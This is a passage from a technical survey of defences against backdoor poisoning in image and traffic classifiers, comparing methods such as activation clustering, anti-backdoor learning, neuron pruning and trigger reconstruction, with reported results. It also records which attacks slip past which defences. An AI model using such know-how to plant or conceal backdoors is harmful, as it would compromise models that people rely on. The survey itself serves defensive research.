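K-means produces two groups whether or not the data are poisoned, so the trainer needs a way to tell whether one group is poisoned. The quickest is to compare their sizes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean labels split fairly evenly, at most 70 to 30, while a label with 15% poisoned examples usually split 85 to 15. Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer the examples are to their own group than to the other one. Clean labels scored at most 0.11, but poisoned ones ranged from 0.09 to 0.33, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

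The most reliable check requires a second training run. The trainer removes the suspicious group, trains a new network without it and uses that network to classify the removed examples. The new network classifies most genuine 0s as 0, but it assigns poisoned examples to the class they had before the attacker relabelled them, as happened for 90–98% of the removed images in the handwritten-digit tests. The trainer can also identify the source class from these results.

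With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clustering assigned 99.97% of the images to the correct group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on a traffic-sign dataset or on film reviews whose trigger was an invented user name at the end of the text. To repair the digit network, Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned images their original labels and continued training. The repair took 14 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch, and reduced the error on a mix of clean and triggered images from about a third to less than 2%.

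These were easy cases, with small images and fixed, visible triggers. Guo and colleagues point out that the two groups can overlap when the trigger is subtler, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. The spectral-signature experiments included some single-pixel triggers on the same dataset, and that method still removed most of the poisoned images. One possible explanation is that k-means clusters on all the variation within a label. When the poisoned group is small or close to the clean one, k-means may separate two kinds of clean aeroplane images instead of separating the poisoned images from the clean ones.

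### Using the speed of learning

Both methods above are applied after training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) instead use the loss during the first few epochs. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned examples separately. In all nine cases, the loss fell faster on the poisoned examples, because a trigger that always predicts the same label is easier to learn than the difference between cats and dogs. In six cases, the loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs.

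It isn't enough to flag the low-loss examples at, say, the fifth epoch. The average hides poisoned examples whose loss is still high, and for some attacks 50 missed examples are enough to plant the backdoor. Waiting doesn't help either, because by the twentieth epoch many clean examples also have a low loss. Anti-backdoor learning therefore changes the loss function for the first 20 of 100 epochs to

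$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell\right],\qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on an example. Above 0.5, training proceeds as usual. Below 0.5, which means that the network gives the example's label a probability of more than 61%, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This holds the clean examples near the threshold, while the poisoned ones tend to drop below it because their loss falls so quickly.

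At epoch 20, the trainer flags the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, these are 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. For the remaining 80 epochs, the trainer minimises the network's loss on the other 99% and maximises it on the flagged images. This is meant to make the network unlearn the link between trigger and target label, even though some 4,500 poisoned images in the other 99% still reinforce that link.

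On average over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, success fell from 99.4% to 7.3% and clean accuracy from 96.8% to 95.3%. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, success fell from 99.6% to 6.0%. Some attacks succeeded more often than these averages. One that blends a second picture into the whole image still succeeded 16–25% of the time, and one that combines features from several classes succeeded 30% of the time on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also compared the 1% of examples they flagged with those that activation clustering and spectral signatures would flag. Those two methods were accurate on two attacks with compact triggers and poor on four others.

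Wang and colleagues object that learning speed is a weak basis for a defence, because an attacker can slow the learning down. In an all-to-all attack, the network has to recognise the original class before it can shift its answer to the next class, so it can hardly learn the backdoor before the clean task. They tested this with ResNet-18 networks, and the table gives the attack success rates after each defence. ImageNet-10 is another small subset of ImageNet.

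| Dataset and attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 100% | 57.4% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 92.0% | 5.3% | 83.5% |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 99.8% | 98.6% | 0.9% |
| GTSRB, all-to-all | 97.4% | 1.2% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet-10, all-to-one | 99.1% | 98.4% | 6.8% |
| ImageNet-10, all-to-all | 59.8% | 23.4% | 50.5% |

The objection holds up, but the table also shows that activation clustering works best against all-to-all attacks, where anti-backdoor learning fails. This is probably because the poisoned examples under each label in an all-to-all attack come from a single class and form a compact group, while those in an all-to-one attack come from every other class. Chen and colleagues' digit experiments used the all-to-all rule, which may have helped their results. Anti-backdoor learning also failed against all-to-one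 attacks on two older network designs, with attack success rates of 100% on CIFAR-10, although Wang and colleagues used its default settings without tuning it for those networks.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracks how much information the network's layers retain about inputs and labels during training. The way this measure changed differed among six attacks, so a rule tuned to one attack may miss another.

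Several newer methods try to make the split less dependent on a fixed threshold. Iwahana and colleagues list some, including one that repeatedly moves examples between a clean and a poisoned pool and one that gradually removes false alarms from the poisoned pool. HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), first splits the data in half. Over several rounds, it trains a reference network that becomes increasingly specific to the backdoor and uses it to improve the split. It then trains the final network on the examples it classifies as clean. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) instead selects examples to keep. It adds up the uncertainty of the network's predictions for each example during training. Poisoned examples have low totals because the network's predictions for them quickly become confident. Both methods need only the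 suspect training set.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) also requires no extra data, but it avoids the search for poisoned examples. The trainer adds a branch to the network that provides an easy path from input to label during training. Because the network learns the backdoor early and easily, the backdoor is meant to form in this branch, which the trainer removes afterwards. The trainer chooses in advance where the backdoor neurons should be, so there is no need to find them.

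### From flagged examples to neurons

The methods so far end with a cleaner network, and none of them needs to name a neuron. But once the trainer has a set of flagged examples, ranking the neurons takes little extra work. Without the trigger, they can't calculate the trigger-activated change, but they can compare group averages:

$$D_k = \frac{\text{mean of } a_k \text{ over flagged examples} - \text{mean of } a_k \text{ over a comparison group}}{s_k},$$

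where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of neuron $k$'s activation within the groups.

Which neurons stand out depends on the comparison group. Suppose the flagged examples are 3s and 7s with a black square and the label 0. Compared with genuine 0s, they more strongly activate the neurons that detect the square and those that detect the strokes of a 3 or a 7. Compared with ordinary 3s and 7s, which have the same strokes, they more strongly activate the square detectors and the neurons that support the answer 0. Neurons that rank high in both comparisons are the best candidates for trigger detectors. This rule leaves out neurons that only pass the effect on to the label 0, so a trainer who wants the whole route to the output should also keep the list from the comparison with ordinary 3s and 7s.

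Flagging errors weaken the comparison. Let $p$ be the share of flagged examples that are poisoned and $r$ the share of poisoned examples in a comparison group with the same label. If the errors are random, the measured difference is $(p-r)$ times the true one. Spectral signatures with the correct limit of 250 flag 375 images under the target label. If these include all 250 poisoned images, the measured difference is two thirds of the true one. The 500 images flagged by anti-backdoor learning may all be poisoned, but 4,500 more remain among the 9,500 other images with the target label, so the difference shrinks to about half. Ordinary images of the source classes make a better comparison group here, because all the poisoned images in an all-to-one attack carry the target label.

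Spectral signatures also give a rough ranking of the neurons as a by-product. The direction $v$ has one entry for each activation in the layer. If $v$ points along $\Delta$, its largest entries correspond to the activations that differ most between poisoned and clean examples.

A different route is to recover the trigger itself. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, calculate for every training image how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. They model this list of gradients as $z = \theta\mu + g$, where $\mu$ is the trigger's pattern, $g$ is random noise, and $\theta$ is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones. Then

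$$\mathbb{E}\left[zz^\top\right] = \varepsilon\,\mu\mu^\top + \eta I,$$

where $\eta$ is the variance of the noise and $I$ the identity matrix. The top direction of this matrix is $\mu$. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the recovered pattern resembled the real trigger in position and appearance, both for faint overlays and for single pixels. They use it to relabel the poisoned images and retrain the network, with neither a clean set nor an estimate of the poisoning rate. A trainer could also add the pattern to clean images and measure the trigger-activated change directly, provided that the pattern is good enough to activate the backdoor.

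Chan and Ong's argument relies on "poison" neurons that are active only when the trigger is present and have larger weights than other neurons, since they have to outweigh the evidence for the true class. They cite experiments for the first property but infer the second from a toy network with three hidden neurons, so large weights are a weaker clue than a strong response to the trigger.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to the network's connections. Its method works on a trained network but needs data that contain the trigger, so it suits a trainer who still has the suspect dataset. For a single input, a network with ReLU neurons behaves like a weighted sum of its input features, because each neuron is either off or passes its sum on unchanged. The contribution of feature $j$ to the output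 for input $i$ is therefore $\beta_{ij}x_{ij}$, the feature's effective weight times its value. The method clusters the inputs by these contributions, treats the largest cluster as normal and lists the features whose contributions differ most in the other clusters. An analyst then checks whether the difference looks suspicious.

The method removes the backdoor using active paths, which are chains of connections that run from a feature to the output through neurons that are switched on. It finds the paths that are often active for the suspicious cluster and sets their first weights, between the trigger feature and the first hidden layer, to zero. This identifies connections rather than neurons, but it shows which first-layer neurons receive the trigger.

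Høyheim and colleagues tested this method on a classifier that separates harmless from malicious network traffic. The trigger was an unusual value in one of 121 features, the maximum "time to live" of the data packets, and 1% of the data contained it. The backdoored classifier recognised 91.3% of malicious traffic without the trigger and 5.2% with it. After the removal, both figures were 90.9%. With a trigger that spanned two features, detection of triggered malicious traffic rose from 0% to 90.5%. The method needs no clean dataset and no retraining. However, the evidence comes from one simulated dataset, and the researchers planted both backdoors themselves. It also helped that the trigger occupied whole columns of a table, which an analyst can inspect by name because each has a fixed meaning, unlike a pixel in a photograph.

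### Neurons with a mixed distribution

Zheng and colleagues skip the search for poisoned examples. Their pre-activation study begins with the observation that, over many images, the values a typical neuron produces before ReLU roughly follow a bell curve. If the neuron responds to the trigger, the poisoned images form a second bell curve with a different centre. For a poisoning rate $\rho$, the neuron's values over the whole training set follow the mixture

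$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2).$$

In a neuron that ignores the trigger, the two curves coincide and the mixture is again a single bell curve.

The first detection rule measures the difference with entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its values. Among all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy. The trainer trains a network on the suspect data, rescales each neuron's values to a variance of 1 and calculates their entropy. A pure bell curve has an entropy of 1.42. If 10% of the images are poisoned and the trigger shifts the neuron by five standard deviations, the entropy drops to about 1.15. With 1% poisoned, it would be about 1.36, which is much harder to distinguish from a pure bell curve. In each layer, the trainer removes the neurons whose entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations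 below the layer's average, with $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10. The trainer doesn't retrain the network and needs neither clean images nor a guess at which examples are poisoned.

The second rule is for someone who has the trained network and a few clean images but no poisoned data. It uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each neuron's output. During training, this layer stores a running mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ (here the values of the whole mixture), and these remain in the finished network. The user measures the same neuron's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on clean images and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

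$$D_k = \log\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The divergence is zero if the stored and measured values agree, and about 0.28 for a neuron when 10% of the data is poisoned and the shift is five standard deviations. The rule flags neurons whose divergence is unusually high for their layer.

Zheng and colleagues tested both rules on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. The second rule used 500 clean images.

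| Attack | Success before | Success, entropy rule | Success, batch-norm rule | Clean accuracy: before / entropy / batch-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, all-to-one | 100% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 93.9 / 93.9 / 93.6% |
| Sticker, all-to-all | 93.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 94.6 / 94.5 / 94.3% |
| Clean-label | 98.8% | 0.9% | 7.0% | 95.0 / 94.4 / 94.1% |
| Warped image | 99.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 94.1 / 93.8 / 94.1% |
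| Blended picture | 99.6% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 94.2 / 93.7 / 94.2% |
| Reflection | 98.4% | 8.9% | 6.5% | 94.2 / 93.4 / 93.7% |
| Trigger varies by image | 97.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 93.9 / 93.2 / 93.2% |

Zheng and colleagues write that both rules bring the success rate below 1%, but in their own results this holds for only four of the seven attacks with the entropy rule and two with the batch-norm rule. The results are still strong, particularly because removing the flagged neurons lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, both rules brought the success rate below 2% for every attack except the reflection attack, which still succeeded 17% of the time after the entropy rule and 24% after the batch-norm rule. They suspect that a reflection shifts the neurons less, so the two bell curves overlap.

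A neuron can have an odd distribution even when there is no trigger. For example, a neuron that detects wheels will have two groups of values in CIFAR-10, where a fifth of the images are cars or lorries. The rule works only if backdoor neurons are more extreme than such natural detectors. The small loss of accuracy suggests that they were, or that the network could do without the useful neurons the rule removed by mistake.

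### Resetting neurons during training

NONE, the training algorithm that Wang and colleagues propose as an alternative to relying on learning speed, finds suspicious neurons and poisoned examples in the same loop. Its starting point is a geometric argument. Take an image with only three pixels, $(x, y, z)$, and a trigger that sets $z$ to a fixed value $z_t$. Adding the trigger moves every image to the plane $z = z_t$, wherever it was before. For the attack to work on all images, the network has to assign the target label to the entire plane. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger with a 100% success rate and no working variants always corresponds to exactly one such flat region, which they call a hyperplane. (If the trigger covers several pixels, the region has fewer dimensions than a hyperplane in the strict sense, but it is still flat.)

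Ordinary classes rarely have flat boundaries, but a ReLU network can produce one. A ReLU neuron is linear while its input stays on one side of zero, so if many neurons stay on the positive side, whole layers become linear and can form a flat region. In a backdoored ResNet-18 whose backdoor neurons were known, the inputs to those neurons were positive when the trigger was present. The neurons did not show this pattern on clean images, and neither did the neurons of a clean network.

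The algorithm repeats the following steps until training ends:

1. Train the network in the usual way and record every neuron's values before ReLU on all the training examples.
2. Mark a neuron as compromised if its values are positive on at least a share $\theta$ of the examples, with $\theta = 0.95$.
3. Split each compromised neuron's values into a low and a high cluster, at the point that makes the clusters as compact and as far apart as possible.
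4. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the low cluster, which serves as the reference for clean inputs. Delete every example in the high cluster whose value is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations from $\mu$.
5. Give the compromised neurons fresh starting weights and continue training on the remaining examples.

Step 2 doesn't fit the argument very well. A neuron that responds only to the trigger, like those in *BadNets*, has positive values only on the few poisoned examples, so it would fail this test as written. The implementation also uses the quality of the split in step 3 to set the threshold, which may be how it catches such neurons.

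The algorithm works well. For all-to-one attacks on ResNet-18, it lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 0.8% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 94.1% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.7% to 96.4% on GTSRB. On ImageNet-10, the success rate fell from 99.1% to 0.1%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 89.8% to 86.3%. For the all-to-all attacks that anti-backdoor learning failed to stop, the algorithm lowered the success rate to about 1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 6.6% on ImageNet-10. On CIFAR-10, at least 98.8% of the examples it deleted were poisoned, and it found at least 99.2% of the poisoned examples.

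NONE fails against large triggers. In tests on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, a 9 by 9 trigger succeeded 5% of the time after training with NONE, a 15 by 15 trigger 32% of the time, and a 20 by 20 trigger almost always. Wang and colleagues consider such large triggers impractical because anyone who looks at the data would notice them. This is reasonable for a solid 20 by 20 patch, which covers 39% of the picture, but someone training on a million images may not look at many of them.

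### Backdoors that nobody planted

A network can also learn a backdoor from clean data. If a pattern in the training set is strongly associated with one label, adding it to other images may make the network predict that label. An attacker who finds the pattern by analysing the network can use it as a trigger. Wang and colleagues call this a natural backdoor. They trained two networks on clean CIFAR-10 data and tested such patterns at sizes from 2% to 12% of the image. On average, the patterns succeeded 87.6% of the time on one network and 71.9% on the other.

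With NONE, these figures fell to 34.2% and 37.5%, a far weaker result than for planted backdoors. Clean accuracy also fell more, from 91.0% to 86.9% and from 90.8% to 81.8%. This makes sense if the neurons that respond to a natural trigger also help to recognise the class. Resetting a neuron that detects antlers makes the network worse at recognising deer, but one that detects only a yellow square can be reset without harming accuracy.

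Methods that flag altered examples can't detect backdoors that arise in normal training, because no one has altered any examples. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on images with natural triggers. The silhouette scores for sets containing these images overlapped with those for purely clean sets, and some clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers.

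A flagged neuron alone is therefore not evidence of an attack. The trainer can look at the training examples that activate it most strongly. If they are a mixture of mislabelled images with the same small pattern, someone probably planted the pattern. If they are correctly labelled images of one class, the neuron may belong to a natural backdoor or simply be a good class detector. Clean-label attacks are harder to identify because their poisoned images are also correctly labelled, so the trainer can recognise them only by the repeated pattern.

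## Searching a finished model or checkpoint with clean examples

A user who downloads a trained network usually has only the weights and perhaps a few hundred trusted images. Without the trigger, they can't look for signature neurons by their response to it and have to use some other property. Researchers have tried several, each with its own search method.

A trainer can run the same searches on a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. This is useful if the original data are gone or if an earlier filter may have missed some poisoned examples. The experiments below used fully trained networks. A very early checkpoint may not contain the backdoor yet, although the anti-backdoor learning experiments suggest that networks often learn it within a few epochs.

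### Neurons that are quiet on clean inputs

The oldest assumption is that a network stores the backdoor in neurons it doesn't otherwise need. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found neurons in face and speech recognition networks that respond only to the trigger, like those in *BadNets*. Their search runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. It then removes the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount.

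They tried this on three attacks. In the face-recognition attack, a particular pair of sunglasses makes the network recognise anyone as the same person. In the speech attack, a noise pattern makes it classify each spoken digit as the next one up. The traffic-sign attack uses a sticker and is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. When they allowed accuracy to fall by 4%, removing neurons lowered attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign figures are relative losses of accuracy, so 35% means that the network classified signs with the sticker correctly about 65% as often as clean ones.

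This method locates signature neurons only coarsely. Attack success fell sharply only after 68–82% of the layer had been removed, and the first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. The signature neurons are among those removed, but the ranking can't separate them from neurons that do nothing.

Fine-pruning adds a short round of training on clean data after the neurons are removed. This reduced attack success to 0%, 2% and 29%, with clean accuracy at most 0.2 percentage points below the original. Training on clean data without removing any neurons left attack success at 44% for the speech attack and 92% for the traffic-sign attack. Liu and colleagues explain that neurons that are inactive on clean inputs get no weight updates from them. But clean training alone completely removed the backdoor from the face network, which is hard to explain if the backdoor's neurons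 were all inactive on clean faces. An attacker can also train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use, as the section on checking the neurons describes.

### Neurons that can force one label

A neuron's activity on clean images may be less informative than what it could do if it were more active. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, a different group, test this directly. Their method, artificial brain stimulation, runs a clean image through the network, holds all the other neurons of a layer at their recorded values and varies the activation of a single neuron. Write $Z_t(v;x)$ for the score of label $t$ on image $x$ when neuron $k$ has the activation $v$, and $Z_t(x)$ for the undisturbed score. The neuron's lift for that label is

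$$E_{k,t} = \min_{x}\left[\max_v Z_t(v;x) - Z_t(x)\right],$$

where the minimum covers clean images that belong to other labels. The search ranks neurons by the difference between their largest lift and their second-largest.

The method takes the minimum over images because a trigger has to work on every image, whereas an ordinary feature detector may raise a label's score a lot on one image and hardly at all on another. It subtracts the second-largest lift to exclude neurons for features that several classes share. In one CIFAR-10 network, for example, an ordinary neuron raised the scores of labels 0 and 7 by similar amounts.

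In a ReLU network, $Z_t$ as a function of $v$ consists of straight segments. Calculating every bend exactly takes hours for a large network, so the method samples the curve and adds more points wherever it isn't straight.

Stimulation alone doesn't show that a neuron is connected to a trigger. In the earlier example, raising neuron A, B or C far enough would force the answer 0, although A is simply evidence for a genuine zero. The method therefore tries to construct a trigger for each of the ten best candidates, by searching for a small image pattern that strongly activates the candidate while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible. This search tends to fail for ordinary neurons, because whatever activates one of them usually activates others too. If it produces a pattern, the user adds the pattern to other clean images and counts how many receive the target label.

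Liu and colleagues scanned 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one clean image per label. For the backdoored models, the best patterns redirected 77% to 100% of the test images, and nearly always at least 90%. Depending on the type of model, an average of two to eight of the ten candidate neurons led to patterns almost as good as the best one, so a working trigger could often be rebuilt from more than one neuron.

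Knowing which neuron to activate helps the search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that doesn't examine neurons, looks for a small pattern that makes the network output a given label. For a network with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target, it found something close to the rectangle from 60% of its random starting points and what looked like a wing from the other 40%.

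Stimulation can also make a clean model look almost backdoored. In some clean CIFAR-10 models, the best pattern redirected 80% of the images, only ten percentage points below the weakest backdoored models on that dataset. Some of these patterns looked like antlers and made the model classify other images as deer, which makes them natural backdoors of the kind described in the previous section. The method assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough and that a single trigger sends every class to the same label, so it isn't designed for all-to-all attacks, where no label's score should rise on every image.

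### Neurons that are sensitive to small weight changes

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, change all the neurons at once, but only slightly. They multiply each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its constant by $1+\xi$, keeping $\delta$ and $\xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and choose the values that most reduce accuracy on clean images. With the same budget $\epsilon$, two backdoored ResNet-18 networks made more mistakes than a clean one, and most of their mistakes went to the target label even though no image contained a trigger. The proposed reason is that a trigger neuron's output is normally close to zero, and the right weight changes can switch it on. A single change of 40% would have little effect on a nearly silent neuron, but changes in successive layers can compound.

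Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) turns this observation into a search. Each neuron gets a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and the method solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\left[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\right].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the clean set, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constants, and $\odot$ multiplies everything belonging to a neuron by that neuron's number. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging weight changes. The outer minimisation lowers the neurons' numbers until the network is accurate both with and without those changes. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the damaged network counts for 80% of the objective.

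The algorithm starts with every mask at 1, then alternates between one step that makes the weight changes more harmful and one step that improves the masks. After 2,000 rounds, it removes every neuron with a mask below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has about 4,800 neurons but 11 million weights, so there are few enough masks to learn from a small clean set.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and $\epsilon = 0.4$, ANP lowered the success rate of five attacks from 93–100% to less than 1%, and that of a clean-label attack to 4%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. When Wu and Wang trained the masks without weight changes, no mask came close to zero, so these changes are necessary to expose the neurons.

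More damage doesn't always expose them better, as the results for an attack that blends a second picture into the image show.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Steps to find the weight changes | Neurons removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% |

The last search removed the most neurons and still left almost a third of the attack intact. Strong weight changes make ordinary neurons sensitive too, and the ranking mixes them with those that matter to the attack, so a long list of suspicious neurons can be worse than a short one.

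The cut-off transfers between networks better than a fixed share of neurons would. Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 worked for four architectures. By contrast, ResNet-18 needed more than 5% of its neurons removed, while MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, lost much of its accuracy when more than 5% were removed. Results also depend on which layer is searched. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer cut attack success to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.4% and clean accuracy at 92.5%.

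*BAN* uses the same kind of weight changes to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. The changes alone are an unreliable test because their effect varies a lot between random starting points. The method therefore also splits the activations of the last layer before the label scores, $g(x)$, by learning a mask $m$ that minimises

$$L(h(g(x)\odot m),\,y) - L(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y) + \lambda|m|,$$

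where $h$ is the final layer. The first term keeps the activations that lead to the correct label, and the second leaves those that lead away from it outside the mask. The penalty $\lambda|m|$ keeps the mask small. Without it, the easiest solution is to keep every activation, and then nothing remains to examine.

The user then runs clean images through the damaged network and passes on only the activations outside the mask. If the predictions concentrate on one label, the model probably has a backdoor with that target. For an all-to-all backdoor, the user has to examine the predictions for each class separately. *BAN* reports a detection rate almost ten percentage points higher on average than BTI-DBF, which separates the activations in a similar way but doesn't change the weights. The method classifies the model as a whole. Its mask roughly divides the last layer but doesn't rank the neurons.

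### Neurons that survive unlearning

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) makes the network forget its ordinary task and examines what is left. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, do this in three steps:

1. **Unlearn.** Adjust all the weights to increase the loss on the clean set, and stop when accuracy is no better than guessing. The clean set contains no triggers, so this mainly destroys what the network knows about ordinary images.
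2. **Recover.** Fix the damaged weights and give each neuron a mask that starts at 1 and can only move between 0 and 1. Adjust the masks to reduce the loss on the same clean images.
3. **Prune.** Return to the original network and remove the neurons whose masks ended up low. Lower masks go first, and the removal stops when the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

After the first step, the network tends to give every clean image the target label, which also reveals the target label to the user. Li and colleagues explain the low masks by saying that the recovery reuses backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. A simpler explanation is also possible. The masks can only turn neurons down, and if the damaged network labels every image "0", turning down the neurons that push towards 0 is an effective way to reduce the loss.

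The unlearning has to change individual weights, while the recovery must only scale whole neurons. If both steps work at the same level, the recovery largely reverses the unlearning and the backdoor remains. Recovery without unlearning doesn't reduce attack success at all.

Using 500 clean images, RNP lowered average attack success across twelve CIFAR-10 attacks from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. ANP lowered average attack success to 14.3% and fine-pruning lowered it to 56.5%. RNP also removed fewer neurons. Against the sticker attack, it removed 41, less than 1% of the network, while ANP removed 94. The two methods differed most on an attack that makes the backdoor's internal features resemble clean ones. ANP removed 199 neurons and the attack still succeeded 74.8% of the time, while RNP removed 155 and lowered success to 1.8%. ANP did better against a trigger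 that varies from image to image, lowering attack success to 9.2%, compared with 15.2% for RNP.

Too much unlearning makes the network collapse, and the masks then remove useful neurons. Li and colleagues also report that the method performs poorly when the poisoning rate is 1% or less, and that it lowers clean accuracy too much on compact networks such as EfficientNet.

### Reconstructing the trigger-activated change

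All the searches so far look for a symptom of the backdoor. In their November 2025 paper on reconstructing trigger-activated changes, Iwahana and colleagues instead try to use clean images to recover the change a trigger makes to the activations in the last layer before the label scores. They expect this change to be small, because attackers keep triggers inconspicuous, but large enough to produce the target label on any image. Their method therefore looks for the smallest single change that would give every image that label.

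For a label $k$, it solves

$$s_k = \arg\min_s \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top\left(g(x_i)+s\right)\ge 0$$

for every clean image $x_i$ and every other label $j$. Here $w_k$ is the list of weights from the last layer to label $k$. The condition means that once $s$ is added, label $k$ scores at least as high as label $j$. The same $s$ has to work for all the images, just as one trigger does.

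The 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images and nine competing labels give 22,500 conditions, which reduce to nine. For each competing label, only the image that is hardest to move matters, because if $s$ works for that image, it works for the others. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the single best answer. A solution is guaranteed to exist if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are labels and no weight difference $w_k-w_j$ is a combination of the others.

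The solution has a simple form:

$$s_k = \sum_{j\ne k}\lambda_j\,(w_k-w_j),\qquad \lambda_j\ge 0.$$

The reconstructed change is a weighted sum of differences between the final layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, nine numbers $\lambda_j$ therefore determine this change for every neuron in the layer.

The four-neuron example from the section on known triggers illustrates what this can recover. The target score on an average clean image was −0.72. If the target competes with one label whose score is fixed at 3, the change has to add 3.72 to the target score.

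| Neuron | Weight to target label | True change | Reconstructed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +4.1 | +2.38 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.1 | +1.49 |
| C | 0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| D | −0.6 | −2.0 | −1.79 |

The reconstruction ranks A first and correctly identifies D as helping the attack by becoming less active. It gives C no credit, although C responds to the trigger, because C can't affect the answer. Its real mistake is with B, because the weights show that B could help produce the target label but not whether the trigger uses it.

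In the real networks, the reconstructed and true changes were strongly correlated across neurons. However, the assumption that the true change is small won't always hold. For example, the DFBA attack causes an extreme response in a single channel, which a search for the smallest change won't necessarily reproduce.

#### Finding the target label

Since the user doesn't know the target, the method calculates $s_k$ for every label and compares the lengths $\lVert s_k\rVert$. Backdoor training moves the boundary of the target class closer to the other classes, so that a trigger can push any image across it. The smallest change that forces the target label should then be unusually short. The method converts each length to

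$$z_k = \frac{\lVert s_k\rVert-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the labels, and flags a label whose $z_k$ is below a threshold.

Iwahana and colleagues tested this with six all-to-one attacks on ResNet-18, including ones that used stickers, a blended picture, a warped image or triggers that vary by image.

| Dataset | $z$ of the target label | $z$ of the next-lowest label | Lowest $z$ in a clean network | Threshold |
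|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.92 to −2.35 | −0.55 to −0.14 | −1.48 | −2.0 |
| GTSRB | −4.65 to −2.66 | −1.52 to −1.25 | −1.52 | −2.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −6.85 to −4.18 | −2.61 to −1.94 | −2.45 | −3.5 |

The method found the right label in all 18 networks and flagged nothing in the three clean ones. The thresholds have to differ partly because the number of labels limits how low $z_k$ can go. With ten labels, it can't go below −3, so the CIFAR-10 values are almost as extreme as possible. With 200 labels, it can go much lower. The threshold of −2.0 would have wrongly flagged a label in the clean Tiny-ImageNet network. A user with an unfamiliar dataset would need some clean networks to set the threshold, and three clean networks are too few to estimate how often a threshold causes false alarms.

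The rule also assumes a single target. In an all-to-all attack, every label is a target, so all the changes might be short and none would stand out. Iwahana and colleagues leave backdoors with several target labels to future work.

#### Overlap with the true top-ranked neurons

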